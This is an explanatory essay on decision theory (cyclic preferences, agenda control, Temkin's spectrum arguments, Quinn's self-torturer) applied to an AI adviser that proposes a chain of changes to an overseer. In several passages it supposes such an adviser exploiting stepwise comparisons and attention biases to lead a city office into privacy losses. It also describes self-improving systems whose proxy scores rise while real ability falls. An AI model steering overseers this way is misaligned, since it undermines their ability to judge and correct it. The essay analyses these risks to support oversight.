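# Guarding against stepwise value drift when an AI proposes a chain of improvements

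## The problem and the basic concepts of choice over time

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with decisions people make one after another. Much of the work on it, by philosophers, psychologists and economists, starts from the observation that a person can make a series of choices that each look sensible at the time but together serve them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem in these terms. One of its examples is a worker who always means to save for retirement but always allows herself one more small indulgence first.

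The same problem can come up when an artificial intelligence (AI) system advises people on how to improve something. Suppose the adviser proposes changes one at a time, each of which would improve on the present state, and an overseer (a person or body) accepts or refuses each proposal. When the overseer accepts a change, the new state becomes the present one and the adviser proposes again. This produces a chain, a series of changes in which the overseer compares each change with the state just before it. In AI development, such loops already run with little human involvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which an AI agent proposes updates to its own code or instructions and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing model, accepts or rejects each update.

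A chain of steps can leave people worse off than they were, or holding values they would have rejected at the start, even if every step is an improvement. But if every step is an improvement, the overseer seems to have no reason to refuse one. The question is whether the overseer or the adviser should commit in advance to refusing some steps that look like improvements, possibly including the first.

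An exchange on the forum LessWrong illustrates the difficulty. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagined a person's values being revised repeatedly in the name of greater altruism until they ended up somewhere absurd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied with a short scene in which a human shows the series to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks the human to "identify first forbidden transition, state general rule prohibiting it". One commenter answered that it was the first step, while another chose the last because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them.

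### Four policies

The following example uses invented numbers. A city office handles applications for housing benefit and asks an AI adviser to improve the procedure. The office scores every procedure from 0 to 10 on speed, cost and privacy, with higher scores always better. A high cost score therefore means a cheap procedure, and a high privacy score means that the office collects little personal data.

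| Policy | Speed | Cost | Privacy | Total | Against the policy before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (at the start) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | |
| P1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 17 | better on speed and cost |
| P2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | better on speed and privacy |
| P3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | better on cost and privacy |

The office accepts a proposal if it is better than the current procedure on most of the criteria, and all three steps pass this test. P1 is faster and cheaper than P0 but has half the privacy score. P2 is faster than P1 and slightly more private, but it costs much more. P3 is cheaper and more private than P2, but slower. However, P3 is worse than P0 on speed, cost and privacy, so the office would have rejected it if it had compared the two directly.

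The problem comes from counting criteria without considering how much each one gains or loses. A three-point loss of privacy counts the same as a one-point loss. If the office added up the scores instead, the total would fall by one at every step, and the office would reject P1 immediately.

Adding up the scores has another advantage, whatever the scores are. It gives each policy a fixed value *v* that doesn't depend on which policy it is compared with. If *v*(A) is greater than *v*(B) and *v*(B) is greater than *v*(C), then *v*(A) must be greater than *v*(C), so the rule can't lead in a circle. The office does have to decide how many points of privacy a point of speed is worth, and the simple total treats them as equal. If speed counts triple, the four policies score 30, 31, 32 and 25, so the office accepts the first two steps and refuses the third. No set of positive weights ranks P3 above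 P0.

The loss can also exceed one point on each criterion. Under the "most criteria" rule, the adviser could take the office from (6,6,6) to (7,7,0), then to (8,1,1), then to (2,2,2). Each step also improves two of the three criteria.

### Comparisons that form a cycle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) credits an example with this structure to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). May was criticizing utility theory, which represents a person's preferences by numbers. May argued that in many economic situations no such numbers could fit people's actual preferences even approximately, because preferences sometimes run in a circle, which numbers can't represent.

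*Money-Pump Arguments* defines preferring one option to another as being disposed to rank it higher if one were to compare the two. A city office has no mind, so its acceptance rule has to stand in for its preferences. A pairwise comparison is a judgement between two options that ignores all others, such as comparing P1 with P0 without considering P2 or P3. Transitivity is the condition that if A is better than B, it must also be better than everything that B is better than, and the same condition applies to preferences. The office's rule violates it, because P2 beats P1 and P1 beats P0, but P2 loses to P0, which scores six on both cost and privacy while P2 scores four. A set of comparisons that runs in a circle like this is called a cycle.

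People can have cyclic preferences without counting criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jay, who is choosing among a stimulating job with low pay, a fairly stimulating job with decent pay and a dull job with very good pay. Jay prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because in each case the difference in pay is too small to outweigh the more interesting work. But Jay prefers the third to the first, because the difference in pay between them is large.

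Groups can have cyclic preferences too. In an example that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, a third of the people rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. An overseer who simply follows the majority adopts this cycle, although every citizen has transitive preferences. The office's rule has the same form, with the three criteria in place of the voters.

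McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, the majority cycle generally includes virtually all of them. A series of pairwise majority votes can therefore lead from almost any option to almost any other. It can end at a Pareto-dominated option, one that is worse for some people than an available alternative and better for nobody. If we treat speed, cost and privacy as the voters, P3 is such an option.

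This gives great power to whoever chooses the proposals, but *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) shows that much of that power depends on procedure. The agenda setter is strongest when introducing one alternative at a time, with a vote on each before the next appears, as the adviser does. Voters then have little choice but to vote on each pair as it comes. If the setter must announce the whole agenda first, and the voters know which alternatives beat which, they can vote strategically, and the setter can obtain fewer outcomes. If the original state must enter the voting last, the setter can't obtain anything that the original state would beat. In the office's case, that rules out P2 and P3 and leaves P1.

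Feld and colleagues also found a limit on the setter's power that holds even when the setter can choose any agenda. If every voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever lies closer to it, moving the outcome away from the centre usually takes an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly from side to side. This result doesn't directly protect the office, because its criteria have no favourite points and more is always better. But the chain that ends at (2,2,2) does swing, with privacy dropping from 6 to 0 in the first step. An overseer who looked at the size of each change as well as the number of changes would probably stop there.

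### Ways of choosing along a chain

A decision tree is a diagram of the choices a person may face, with a node for each choice and an outcome at the end of every branch. If the adviser stops after a refusal, the office's tree has three nodes. The office ends up with P0 if it refuses at the first node and P1 if it refuses at the second. At the third, it chooses between P2 and P3.

Some outcomes in such a tree may be soured options. A soured option is exactly like another option except that it is certainly worse in some respect the chooser cares about. For example, (6,6,5) is a soured version of P0, and P3 is P0 soured three times, by one point on each criterion. Someone who gives up an option and ends with a soured version of it has lost something and gained nothing. This makes soured options important in the theory of money pumps, which are series of offers that lead people to pay for what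 they could have kept for free.

The office made a myopic choice at each step with its tree, judging that step as if it were its last choice. Automated evaluation can have the same defect. *Third Eye* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly update themselves, points out that a score taken after one update leaves out the effect of the next.

Surveying all the outcomes beforehand doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the office sees the full list, likes the speed of P2 and accepts two steps to get it. Once it has P2, it prefers P3 under its rule, so it moves on to P3. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, which means picking an attractive plan without considering whether one will later depart from it.

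A foresighted chooser takes later choices into account by backward induction, predicting the last choice first and then working back to the present. At the third node the office would take P3 over P2, so accepting P2 at the second node means ending up with P3. P1 beats P3 on speed and cost, so the office refuses P2. The choice at the first node is therefore between P0 and P1, and the office accepts P1. It ends with (7,7,3), a weak result for privacy but far better than P3 on the other two criteria. This reasoning requires knowing the later proposals in advance, and an adviser who reveals one proposal at a time withholds that knowledge. Some series of offers defeat even a chooser with foresight.

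Resolute choice means following a plan one has adopted, even when one would now choose differently without it. The office might resolve at the outset to accept P1 and nothing further. It would then refuse P2 because of the plan, even though its rule favors accepting. Or it might resolve never to let privacy fall below 5, in which case it refuses the first step of the chain. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a long argument against the view that resolute choice is rational, which other philosophers defend. Precommitment is the wider term for arranging in advance that a later choice will go a certain way, whether by resolve or by an outside constraint, such as a law that forbids the office to collect more data.

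### Three ways a chain can fail

In the story of the four policies, the office's standards never change and its scores are accurate. The only fault is that its comparisons form a cycle. The office could avoid P3 by changing how it compares policies in any one of three ways. It could rank all the options in one order, work out where the chain leads before taking the first step, or make a starting-point comparison, in which it judges each proposal against the state and values at the start of the chain as well as against the last state.

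A chain without a cycle can also fail, because the overseer's values can change along the way. Suppose the office weighs the criteria equally and moves from (6,6,6) to (7,7,5), raising the total from 18 to 19. After some years of collecting more data, its staff care only a quarter as much about privacy, the third criterion. By their new weights, (8,8,1) is worth 16.25 and the present policy 15.25, so they accept it. By their original weights it is worth 17, less than the 18 they started with. Comparing (8,8,1) with the original policy, P0, would not help if they used the new weights, because P0 is then worth only 13.5. A defence has to carry the original values forward, so someone has to set it up while people still hold them. It also has to allow for changes of mind that are improvements, since people sometimes learn that they cared about the wrong things.

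In the remaining case, the values are stable and the comparisons transitive, but the scores miss part of what matters. The office might go from (6,6,6) to (7,7,7) to (8,8,8) while the share of correct decisions, which nobody scores, falls. The scores are then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports this pattern in AI systems that train themselves: the metric they are trained to improve goes up while other abilities decline unnoticed. Moser and colleagues prove that this can continue for a whole chain, using a construction in which every update raises a program's score on a time-limited test but lowers the number of tasks it would get right with more time.

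A commitment to compare each proposal with the starting point does not prevent this if the comparison uses the same scores, because the new state does score higher than the starting point. The overseer has to measure something else. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for individual updates and periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget, so that the slow correct answers show up again and the loss becomes visible.

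## Arguments that "better than" can run in a circle

In the story of the city office, the cycle came from a crude rule that counted criteria and ignored the size of each gain and loss. Some philosophers think that even a chain of real improvements, each judged correctly, may not always end somewhere better than it started. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument, which Stuart Rachels first put forward in 1993 and Larry Temkin has developed over many years.

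### From torture to a mosquito bite

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) begins with two questions he puts to audiences. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. The second concerns two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets and which does no lasting damage. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95 percent of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain in the first case and the life without torture in the second, however long the two lives last.

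The claim that these judgements are common rests on impressions from lecture halls. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, objects that Temkin offers no proper evidence of how common the judgements are. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of concerned benefits to different people, and only a minority of its respondents held both judgements the argument needs.

Still, many people do hold both, and the two can conflict. Let state A be two years of torture, B four years of slightly less intense pain, C eight years of slightly milder pain than B, and so on, doubling the time at each step. State Z, after 25 doublings, is about 67 million years of pain as mild as a mosquito bite. The usual answer to the first question implies that A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must then be better than Z. But the usual answer to the second question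 implies that Z is better than A.

An adviser might propose this series in reverse. Someone at Z faces 67 million years of very mild pain. The adviser offers to halve the time in exchange for slightly stronger pain, which looks like a clear improvement, and then repeats this kind of offer. After accepting 25 offers, the person faces two years of torture.

The argument has four premises, and they can't all be true:

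1. A pain is better than a slightly milder pain that lasts sufficiently longer.
2. A very mild pain, however long it lasts, is better than two years of torture.
3. A finite series of small reductions in intensity leads from the torture to the very mild pain.
4. "Better than", all things considered, is transitive.

Temkin used to conclude that the fourth premise is false. He now says only that one of the premises must be given up, and he compares himself to a juggler who has too many fragile balls and lunges to save each one as it falls.

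The same argument can be made with many people instead of one extremely long life. Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* describes a version about depression. It starts with ten people very seriously depressed six days a week, then moves to fifty people slightly less depressed five days a week, and continues until an enormous number of people feel "pretty down" once a month. Each stage seems worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. Kraut notes that Temkin applies the same reasoning to political freedom. The reversed series is again the worrying one for an overseer, because an adviser could repeatedly propose to restrict far fewer people a little more severely, and so lead from a trivial restriction on a whole population to a drastic loss of freedom for a few.

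### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin explains the conflict by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the features of that outcome. Each outcome could then have a fixed score, and transitivity would follow, as it does when the city office adds up its points. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can change depending on what the outcome is compared with. When people compare A with B, they more or less multiply the intensity of the pain by its duration. When they compare A with Z, they stop multiplying, because torture ruins a stretch of a life and a mosquito bite hardly affects one. If each standard is the right one for its own comparison, all the verdicts can be correct and still form a cycle.

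Kraut illustrates this with a league of three baseball teams. The first always beats the second because it has better pitching, the second beats the third because it has better batting, and the third beats the first because it has better strategy. Two teams can't each be better than the other, since the same standards apply when we compare them in either order, but Kraut argues that we have no such guarantee with three teams.

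Voorhoeve accepts that value may depend on the alternatives but denies that this threatens transitivity. Suppose a health service can save either one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On the view Voorhoeve examines, a person's claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The 10,000 outweigh the one person, and the billions outweigh the 10,000. But a very slight impairment doesn't count at all when someone's life is at stake, so the one person outweighs the billions.

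This looks like a cycle. Voorhoeve replies that "saving the billions" describes two different options. In one, their claims count because nobody's life is at stake; in the other, the service disregards a dying person to help them. Listing the two separately gives a transitive order, from best to worst: the billions when their claims count, the 10,000, the one person, and the billions when their claims don't count.

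Temkin complains that this repair removes what made transitivity useful, which was being able to find the best option by comparing two at a time, without asking what else was available. Voorhoeve answers that transitivity matters more for preventing cases in which every option is worse than some other. In such a case, if one should never choose an option that is worse than another, one can't choose anything.

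In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield reaches a similar conclusion differently, by treating "better than" as relative to a set of available options. Within any one set the relation can be transitive, so at least one option is no worse than any other. The apparent cycles come from combining verdicts from different sets.

Handfield also points out that anyone who combines verdicts in this way may lose more than transitivity. One of Temkin's examples compares three populations. The first is small and very happy. The second adds people with modest lives that are still worth living. The third has the same people as the second, but they are all equally well off and have more total well-being. Temkin judges the first better than the third when they are the only two options. With all three available, the third might be best because its total is highest. Whether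 the first is better than the third would then depend on whether the second is also an option.

This means that an overseer may not be able to rely on an earlier verdict. Suppose the office approved one policy over another when those were the only two options. If value depends on the available options, that approval no longer establishes which of the two is better once a third policy is possible.

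### Cycles from fixed scores

Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, argues that Temkin's two pictures leave out a possibility. Cycles can arise even if each option's value is fixed and internal, provided that the value has several dimensions and the rule for combining them isn't simple addition. The city office was such a case, since none of its scores changed between comparisons.

An example from Muñoz shows that majority rule can give badly wrong results about which option is better. Alan, Betty and Chico must all have the same snack. Apples are worth 10 to Alan, 0 to Betty and 1 to Chico. Bananas are worth 5, 2 and 0 to them, and cherries 0, 1 and 2. The totals are 11 for apples, 7 for bananas and 3 for cherries. Under majority rule, however, apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples, even though switching from apples to cherries gains Betty and Chico only one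 point each and loses Alan ten. Muñoz regards this as a good reason to reject majority rule as a principle of value, whatever its merits in elections.

Other rules that produce cycles are harder to dismiss. Muñoz imagines 100 populations. The first has 10<sup>11</sup> people with a quality of life of 100. Each later population has ten times as many people as the one before and a quality of life one point lower, so the hundredth has 10<sup>110</sup> people at quality 1. Suppose that the population with the higher average quality is better if the difference is at least 99 points, and that otherwise the one with the higher total well-being is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the hundredth. The cycle doesn't depend on small steps, because the first, fiftieth and hundredth populations also form one.

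Rules with this structure are easy to write into a policy. Suppose the city office chooses the procedure with the better privacy score if the scores differ by three points or more, and otherwise chooses the one with the better cost score. Its current procedure scores 6 on privacy and 4 on cost. The adviser proposes one that scores 4 and 5, then one that scores 2 and 6. The office accepts both, because each step loses only two points on privacy and improves the cost score. But the third procedure is four points below the first on privacy, so the office would have refused to move there directly. The threshold was meant to protect privacy, but it doesn't prevent a large loss made in steps smaller than three points.

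### What it costs to reject each premise

Handfield (2014), in *Rational Choice and the Transitivity of Betterness*, thinks the first premise is the weakest. It contains a separate judgement for every neighbouring pair, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong, whereas the second premise is a single judgement about two very different things. If someone were 98 percent sure of each of the 25 judgements between A and Z, and the errors were independent, the chance that all were right would be only about 60 percent.

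Voorhoeve gives a psychological reason to expect errors. Studies find that when two options differ in two respects, people tend to give too much weight to the respect that draws their attention and too little to the one on which the options are similar. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity, so people focus on duration. When people compare torture with a mosquito bite, the difference in intensity is so striking that they give duration less weight. The studies don't show which judgements are wrong, but they suggest that people can't trust all of them. An adviser who paired small losses with large gains could exploit this habit without saying anything false.

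The first premise is hard to reject. One might object that merely doubling the duration is not enough, but Pummer (2018), in *Spectrum Arguments and Hypersensitivity*, notes that the milder pain can be made to last as long as it needs to in order to seem worse. To deny a step in this weaker version, one has to say that somewhere on the spectrum a slight drop in intensity matters so much that no length of time can make up for it, which is hard to believe of any particular pair. The original numbers already go well beyond doubling. In the version by Rachels that Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, each pain lasts a hundred times as long as the one before, and the last goes on for 10<sup>50</sup> years.

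Temkin has suggested that far fewer steps might be enough. A very short man and a very tall man are only seven two-inch steps apart, and seven doublings lead from one year of torture to just 128 years of mild discomfort. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no reason to think pain works like height. Using many steps makes the durations impossible to imagine, but with few steps, each one covers so much of the difference between torture and a mosquito bite that it is no longer obvious whether the longer, milder pain is worse.

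Total utilitarians reject the second premise. Because they judge outcomes by the sum of well-being, they hold that enough mosquito bites are worse than two years of torture. They can add that people have a poor grasp of very large numbers, which makes any intuition about 67 million years suspect. Temkin answers that their view would also justify letting an innocent person suffer unbearable agony for years and then die, if enough people each got one lick of a lollipop. Handfield also designed a shorter series to avoid far-fetched durations, with twelve stages from a month of excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to years of a mosquito bite. Few people would choose the torture over the last stage, and doubts about huge numbers don't help total utilitarians here.

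Rejecting transitivity is harder to defend. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) treat transitivity as part of the general logic of comparatives. They think it sounds as bad as a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup is not better than the dessert. Temkin grants that people may use "better than" transitively, but he is interested in what there is most reason to rank higher, and he doesn't think the meaning of a phrase can settle that.

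A more practical worry is how people should choose when every option is worse than some other. Handfield considers a person who looks over the whole spectrum, finds no best option, and so picks at random. That person might pick the torture, which is absurd. Temkin and Rachels have replied that a sensible person wouldn't act on cyclic preferences, though they were mainly answering the separate charge that others could exploit people who have them. Handfield thinks they still need to explain how a sensible person would choose. Kraut suggests that if the best standard produces a cycle, one can fall back on a second-best standard that doesn't, much as a buyer of one of the three baseball teams could choose the team that scores the most runs. This works, but someone has to choose the fallback, and different fallbacks can favour different options.

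In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues that cycles would undermine even the attempt to limit the damage by refusing bad outcomes whenever good ones are available. Read in the direction of improvement, his series of lives begins with three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly weaker but lasts twice as long, and the pain becomes slightly stronger but lasts half as long. The series ends with about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. By the reasoning behind the first premise, every step is an improvement. But people who share Temkin's intuitions will think the first life good and the last one bad.

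Nebel considers such a cycle impossible, because anything better than something good must itself be good. Anyone who accepts the cycle must give up that principle or deny that anything is good or bad. Nebel therefore rejects the spectrum arguments, although he is unsure exactly where they fail.

### Incomparability and vagueness

A person may be able to reject a step without claiming that it makes things worse. Handfield's 2014 paper describes an imaginary subject who accepts most of the trades along the twelve-stage series but hesitates at two points, one of them between a long flu and a longer migraine. At each point he would rather keep whichever option he already has, even if the experimenters slightly improve the alternative. Handfield interprets the two options as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

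He needs two such gaps. If there were only one, between the flu and the migraine, the migraine would be better than everything milder and longer, including the mosquito bite. The mosquito bite would be better than torture, and torture would be better than every stage down to the flu. By transitivity, the migraine would then be better than the flu, so the two would be comparable after all. A second gap interrupts this chain, so both gaps can exist without violating transitivity.

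Nebel doubts that incomparability can solve the problem in his own series. If two lives are comparable at all, and one is good while the other isn't, the good one must be better. Neighbouring lives in the series are so alike that they are surely comparable, at least in the loose sense of being roughly on a par. So if the first life is good and no life is worse than the one before it, the last life must be good too.

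He prefers to appeal to vagueness, and compares the spectrum to the puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never seems to make a man bald but losing all of them does. Health is a closer parallel because it depends on several things at once. A slight rise in blood sugar shouldn't make someone unhealthy if their blood pressure improves a great deal, but enough such rises will. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, raises a related difficulty. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) offer another explanation for why a faulty step can look right. They argue that in a similar series of populations, some members are only "almost better" than the one before, and that this relation isn't transitive.

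Kraut, however, thinks that Temkin has successfully answered the comparison with baldness. One solution to the baldness puzzle is that a single hair does separate the bald from everyone else. Kraut argues that even if this is right, it would be absurd to treat it as a reason to deny that a much longer pain is worse than a slightly stronger one. Muñoz's three populations also form a cycle under a rule with a sharp cut-off, so vagueness can't produce every cycle. And on some accounts of vagueness, the steps stop being improvements at an exact but unknowable point. An overseer who accepts such an account knows that the chain contains a bad step but can't identify it.

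Even so, rejecting at least one step seems the least damaging response to the pain spectrum. It requires accepting a surprising exception somewhere in a long list of similar judgements, but there is independent evidence that people make such judgements badly. Rejecting transitivity means giving up a principle that much other reasoning relies on, and if Nebel is right, it also threatens the distinction between good and bad outcomes.

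### What this means for taking advice

If "better than" is transitive and the end of a chain is worse than the start, at least one step wasn't an improvement. Comparing the end with the start can therefore reveal an error that every separate check missed, although it doesn't show where the error is. This comparison can also be mistaken. If a total utilitarian is right about the mosquito bites, an overseer who refuses to accept one great harm in place of many small ones is rejecting a real improvement. But if "better than" is transitive, the only problem is mistaken judgements, so an overseer who judged every step perfectly would never need to refuse an improvement.

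If "better than" isn't transitive, an overseer could judge every change correctly and still end up with something worse than the start. Temkin gives the example of a buyer who narrows a choice to seven cars, then compares two at a time and discards the loser. This is legitimate only if no discarded car could beat the eventual winner. An overseer who accepts a change and then forgets the previous state follows the same procedure. Neither a more accurate adviser nor a stricter review of individual proposals would fix this. The overseer would have to keep the earlier states under consideration and decide which comparisons take priority when they conflict.

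## The self-torturer and the choice of a stopping point

People whose comparisons form a cycle still have to decide what to do. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) turns this into a question about when to stop. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out all the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting. Each advance earns him $10,000 and can never be undone.

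Settings that are far apart do feel different, and at the top he is in terrible pain. He has $10 million and would gladly return all of it to go back to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. White (2015) adds in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain need not be extreme at any one moment, because constant pain for the rest of a long life is enough to ruin his life.

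The preferences resemble those in Temkin's spectrum from torture to a mosquito bite, but here the person moves one step at a time and can't go back. He ruins his life if he accepts every offer, but the low settings cause little or no discomfort, so refusing them all would mean giving up easy money. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that he should take some of the money and then stop. It is harder to explain why he should stop at one setting and not the next, and why he should stay there when he would still prefer to advance once more.

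Governments can face the same problem. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives the example of a small rise in British aviation taxes, which might put some people out of work while making a negligible difference to the climate. Many climate policies look pointless one at a time, just as each turn of the dial looks harmless. An AI adviser could create this problem for the city office by repeatedly proposing to ask applicants for one more piece of information, each time with a visible gain in speed and a loss of privacy too small for anyone to notice.

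### Quinn's argument for a plan

Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, lists the assumptions behind Quinn's puzzle:

1. What the self-torturer should do depends only on how well his options satisfy the preferences he actually has.
2. At every setting below 1,000, he is able to advance once and then stop. He doesn't lack willpower.
3. He always prefers stopping at the next setting to stopping at the present one.
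4. He is fully informed and will always do what he rationally should.
5. He prefers staying at 0 forever to ending up at 1,000.

Together these assumptions seem to imply that he both should and shouldn't take the first step. He can always advance once and stop, and would prefer to, so it seems he should advance from every setting. By the fourth assumption, he will then advance every week until he reaches 1,000. But if the first advance leads to 1,000, he should refuse it, because he prefers 0 to 1,000.

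Portmore traces the contradiction to two ways of judging a step. Advancing to 1 looks good if we consider what the self-torturer *could* do next, since he could stop there, but disastrous if we consider what he *would* do and he wouldn't stop. Likewise, the less an overseer can rely on itself to refuse a later change in a chain, the stronger the case for refusing the first.

Portmore's own solution is that, at some settings, the self-torturer could advance only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, which nobody ought to do. This explains how the self-torturer can be right to refuse a step he prefers, but he still needs to know which settings those are.

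Standard decision theory treats cyclic preferences as irrational, so one could also tell the self-torturer to adopt better ones. Quinn thought this avoided the question of how the self-torturer should act given the preferences he has.

Quinn's solution has two parts. The self-torturer should first ignore neighbouring settings and compare ones far enough apart to feel different. Erik Carlson developed this idea in *Cyclical Preferences and Rational Choice* (1996), and White illustrates it with the series 0, 50, 100 and so on. Suppose the self-torturer prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series, but finds 350 worse than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300, with $3 million.

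The second part is to keep to the plan. When the self-torturer reaches 300 he will prefer 301, but he knew that when he made the plan. Quinn holds that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about later preferences. Only new information would justify changing it. Preferring the next setting is therefore not always a sufficient reason to advance, which removes the contradiction.

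This directly answers the question of why he should stay at 300, although many philosophers deny that a plan can have such authority over later preferences. The choice of 300 is partly arbitrary. With steps of 70, the series would include 280 and 350 but not 300. Carlson recommends the finest series that gives a definite answer, but it may be unclear which series that is. Stopping a few settings too early costs the self-torturer only a few tens of thousands of dollars out of millions, so the arbitrariness does little harm when he makes the plan. It matters more when he reaches 300, because he can't point to anything that sets 300 apart from 301.

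### Whether every step is an improvement

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same. They imagine a self-torturer called Alice who repeatedly records how she feels at each setting, using labels such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". Setting 1,000 produces a different mix of labels from setting 0, so at least one advance must change the mix, perhaps by raising the chance of slight discomfort from 18 to 19 percent. They compare Alice to a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change the reading, but if the voltage keeps rising, one of them will move it from 0 to 1.

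A blog post, *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), points out that a third setting can reveal a difference between two others. If 3 feels worse than 1 but no worse than 2, then 2 must be slightly worse than 1, even if nobody can tell by comparing them directly. One commenter, Joe Rachiele, objected that Quinn had ruled out this kind of indirect test too. But Quinn can't rule it out for every pair of adjacent settings. If every setting that felt the same as one member of a pair also felt the same as the other, all the way up the dial, then 1,000 would feel the same as 0.

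Rachiele's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the self-torturer might care only about differences he can notice. A difference he can't notice would then give him no reason to stop. The post's author replied that such preferences are unreasonable and that the self-torturer should change them, but Quinn wanted advice for someone who keeps them.

If unnoticeable differences do count, there may be a best setting. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, explains this with the reasoning economists use to find the best level of pollution. An extra $10,000 is worth less to someone who is already rich, so at some setting the next payment is no longer worth the extra pain. The self-torturer should stop there because it is the best setting, and he has no reason to go on because the next one is worse. This solution answers both questions more simply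 than any of the others.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman raise several objections. One is that the experimenters could increase the payments to make up for the falling value of money. Another concerns harms that don't build up gradually. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each cigarette carries an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing cancer. A person who smokes seven a day for forty years has about a 64 percent chance of getting it. But every cigarette involves the same choice between a small pleasure and a tiny risk, so if the first is worth smoking, all the others are too. Standard theory seems to permit always smoking or never smoking, but not the seemingly sensible choice to smoke a few and quit.

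A defender of standard theory could reply that anyone who finds the total risk too high should take each small risk more seriously. That is useful advice for an overseer. If an overseer approves a thousand updates to a system, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63 percent. Each update may be no riskier than the one before, so the overseer would get no warning from comparing neighbouring versions.

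Single offers are a more serious problem for the idea of a best setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, whose chronic back pain matches the pain at one of the settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and will make no further offers. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, however bad his pain already is. But if the step up from the best setting is a mistake, he should refuse whenever his pain matches that setting. Budolfson notes that even someone certain of being at the best setting might reasonably accept $10,000 for one more step if no other steps were offered. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a solution must explain why a person may accept any of the steps alone but must stop somewhere in the series.

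Even if there is a best setting, the self-torturer may not be able to find it. Budolfson doubts that anyone at setting 0 could even tell roughly where it is, because briefly trying a setting doesn't show what it would be like to live with the pain or the money. He advises the self-torturer to keep advancing until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop.

Budolfson compares this to a game with a secret number between 1 and 1,000. On day *n*, a player who stays in wins $10,000 if the number is greater than *n* and otherwise loses $100. It makes sense to play until the first loss, but only because the loss is small. If it were $10 million, the first day's expected loss of $10,000 would exceed the expected gain of $9,990, and a player who went by expected winnings shouldn't play at all. Budolfson's advice would therefore suit an overseer who can expect to notice harm while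 it is still minor, but not one who might discover it only after a disaster.

### Revising preferences based on similarity

Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider a version in which Alice admits that some steps hurt slightly more but thinks $10,000 is always worth the extra pain. They suspect she is using a common shortcut for comparing two options. Someone using it first checks whether one option is better in every respect. If neither is, they ignore any respect in which the options are similar and decide by the rest. If that doesn't settle the choice, they use some further rule.

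This shortcut can create a cycle, just as the city office's three-point threshold for privacy did. Alice ignores the small difference in pain between neighbouring settings and decides by the money, but when she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the pain outweighs the money.

The psychologist Amos Tversky led experimental subjects into cycles of this kind. When he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake. Voorhoeve and Binmore infer that rational people would revise such preferences once they saw the results, although they grant that people might still feel drawn to their original choices.

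Alice can revise her preferences by comparing each setting with 0 and putting a price on the difference. She might need $60,000 to be as happy staying at 0 as moving to setting 11 with its $110,000. She might also be willing to pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, despite its $7.49 million. Setting 11 is then better than 749, and the best setting is the one she would need the most money to turn down in favor of staying at 0. She should avoid considering similar settings one after another, so that she doesn't fall back on the shortcut. She can then check the results by using 1,000 as the baseline instead. For settings close to 0, she needs a more distant baseline from the start.

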